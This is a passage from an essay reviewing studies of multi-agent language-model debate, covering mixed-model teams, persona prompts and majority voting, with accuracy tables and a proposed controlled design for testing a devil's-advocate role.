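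That experiment also lacked a vote among the different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) included one as a control. It formed 80 teams of three different open models, which talked for three rounds and then voted. The control was a vote on nine separate answers from the same three models. Across four tests, the teams scored 88.4% and the control 89.4%. The gap is small but statistically clear, and it reappeared on a second sample of questions. With teams of four different models, one of them duplicated, the two methods did about equally well.

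A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were, ranging from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones. Mixing models did sometimes help the weaker ones. In 19 cases, a team's discussion beat its best member by at least 10 points. But voting among the same models gained more in those cases, an average of 16.4 points against 13.5 for discussion, even though the cases were selected because discussion did well.

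The best-supported advice for someone with several small models is therefore to let them answer separately and vote. This doesn't apply when the agents hold different documents, or when the task has no short answer to vote on.

### Changing the instructions alone

Ferreira and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions separately from that of model diversity. They tested 23 open models, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in groups of three copies of the same model. In one version, they gave each copy a persona, such as a Zen master who communicates in koans. The table shows average accuracy on 100 questions per test.

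| Test | One agent | Nine answers and a vote | Discussion | Discussion with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

Discussion matched the vote on three tests and scored lower on the fourth, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Giving the agents different personas made discussion worse, and giving them three nearly identical personas did even more harm, lowering scores by 4 to 7 points on the last three tests. Misunderstanding between different characters is therefore unlikely to explain the harm. Playing any part seems to have distracted these models from the question. Varying the randomness of the agents' sampling made no difference.

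This shows that a role can itself do harm, which any benefit from opposition has to outweigh. It doesn't show that a devil's advocate would fail, because a persona isn't an opposing role. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out the opposite risk, that a role prompt may lead a model to explore different answers and the group may gain from that variety even if communication adds nothing.

Personas reduced accuracy less in stronger models. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, discussion with personas beat the matched vote on MMLU (87% against 83%) and CommonsenseQA (91% against 89%). This comparison covers only one model and 100 questions per test, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to larger ones.

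None of these studies used the strongest models of 2026, and no published test on such models seems to separate the effect of roles from that of extra computation. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones make so few errors on standard benchmarks that any method has little left to fix. A useful test on the strongest models would need much harder questions.

### A fair test

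An experiment that isolates the mix of roles would keep the models, the budget and the decision rule the same and change only the instructions. For a devil's advocate, it would need four versions:

| Version | Do agents read one another? | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | No | Answer the question |
| Plain discussion | Yes | Read the other answers and revise |
| Neutral role | Yes | One agent also gets a role of similar length that involves no opposition |
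| Devil's advocate | Yes | One agent must argue against the leading answer |

All four would start from the same first answers, so that none began with an advantage by chance. The vote would then receive extra samples until it had used as many tokens as the discussions. Comparing the devil's advocate with the neutral role would measure the effect of opposition, and comparing plain discussion with the vote would measure the effect of reading other agents' answers. Researchers could then repeat the test with mixed-model groups.

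Some details could spoil the comparison. The advocate shouldn't have to vote for a position it was only told to defend, so every version should exclude the same agent from the final vote or let it state its own view. If one version has a verifier or may stop early, the others need the same option. The context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once) must also be large enough. Ferreira and colleagues first measured a 1.8-point deficit for same-model discussion, but almost all of it disappeared when they enlarged the window. Long transcripts had left some models no room to answer, and the scoring program had counted the blank answers as errors.

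The test would also need far more questions than most of these experiments used. Suppose two versions differ in accuracy by 2 points, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$0.10 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}000$$

questions. They should also choose the wording of the roles on a separate set.

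Smit and colleagues came close to this design in 2023. Using Liang and colleagues' protocol with GPT-3.5, they varied only the percentage of the time that the opposing agent was told to agree with the other agent. More agreement improved accuracy by about 15% on 376 medical exam questions, but more disagreement helped on 50 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. This fits the idea that opposition helps when first answers tend to be wrong. However, the protocol's judge could end a debate early, so changing the instruction may also have changed the amount of computation, and 50 questions is a very small sample.

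The closest test of mode switching is Chang and Chang's comparison of scheduled and fixed contentiousness. Chen and colleagues ran the same pairs of models under competitive, cooperative and hybrid instructions, but their hybrid also checked quotations and skipped debates when the agents agreed. Ferreira and colleagues have the best controls for models, number of answers and voting. To test an adversarial role, they would only need to replace a persona with an instruction to oppose.
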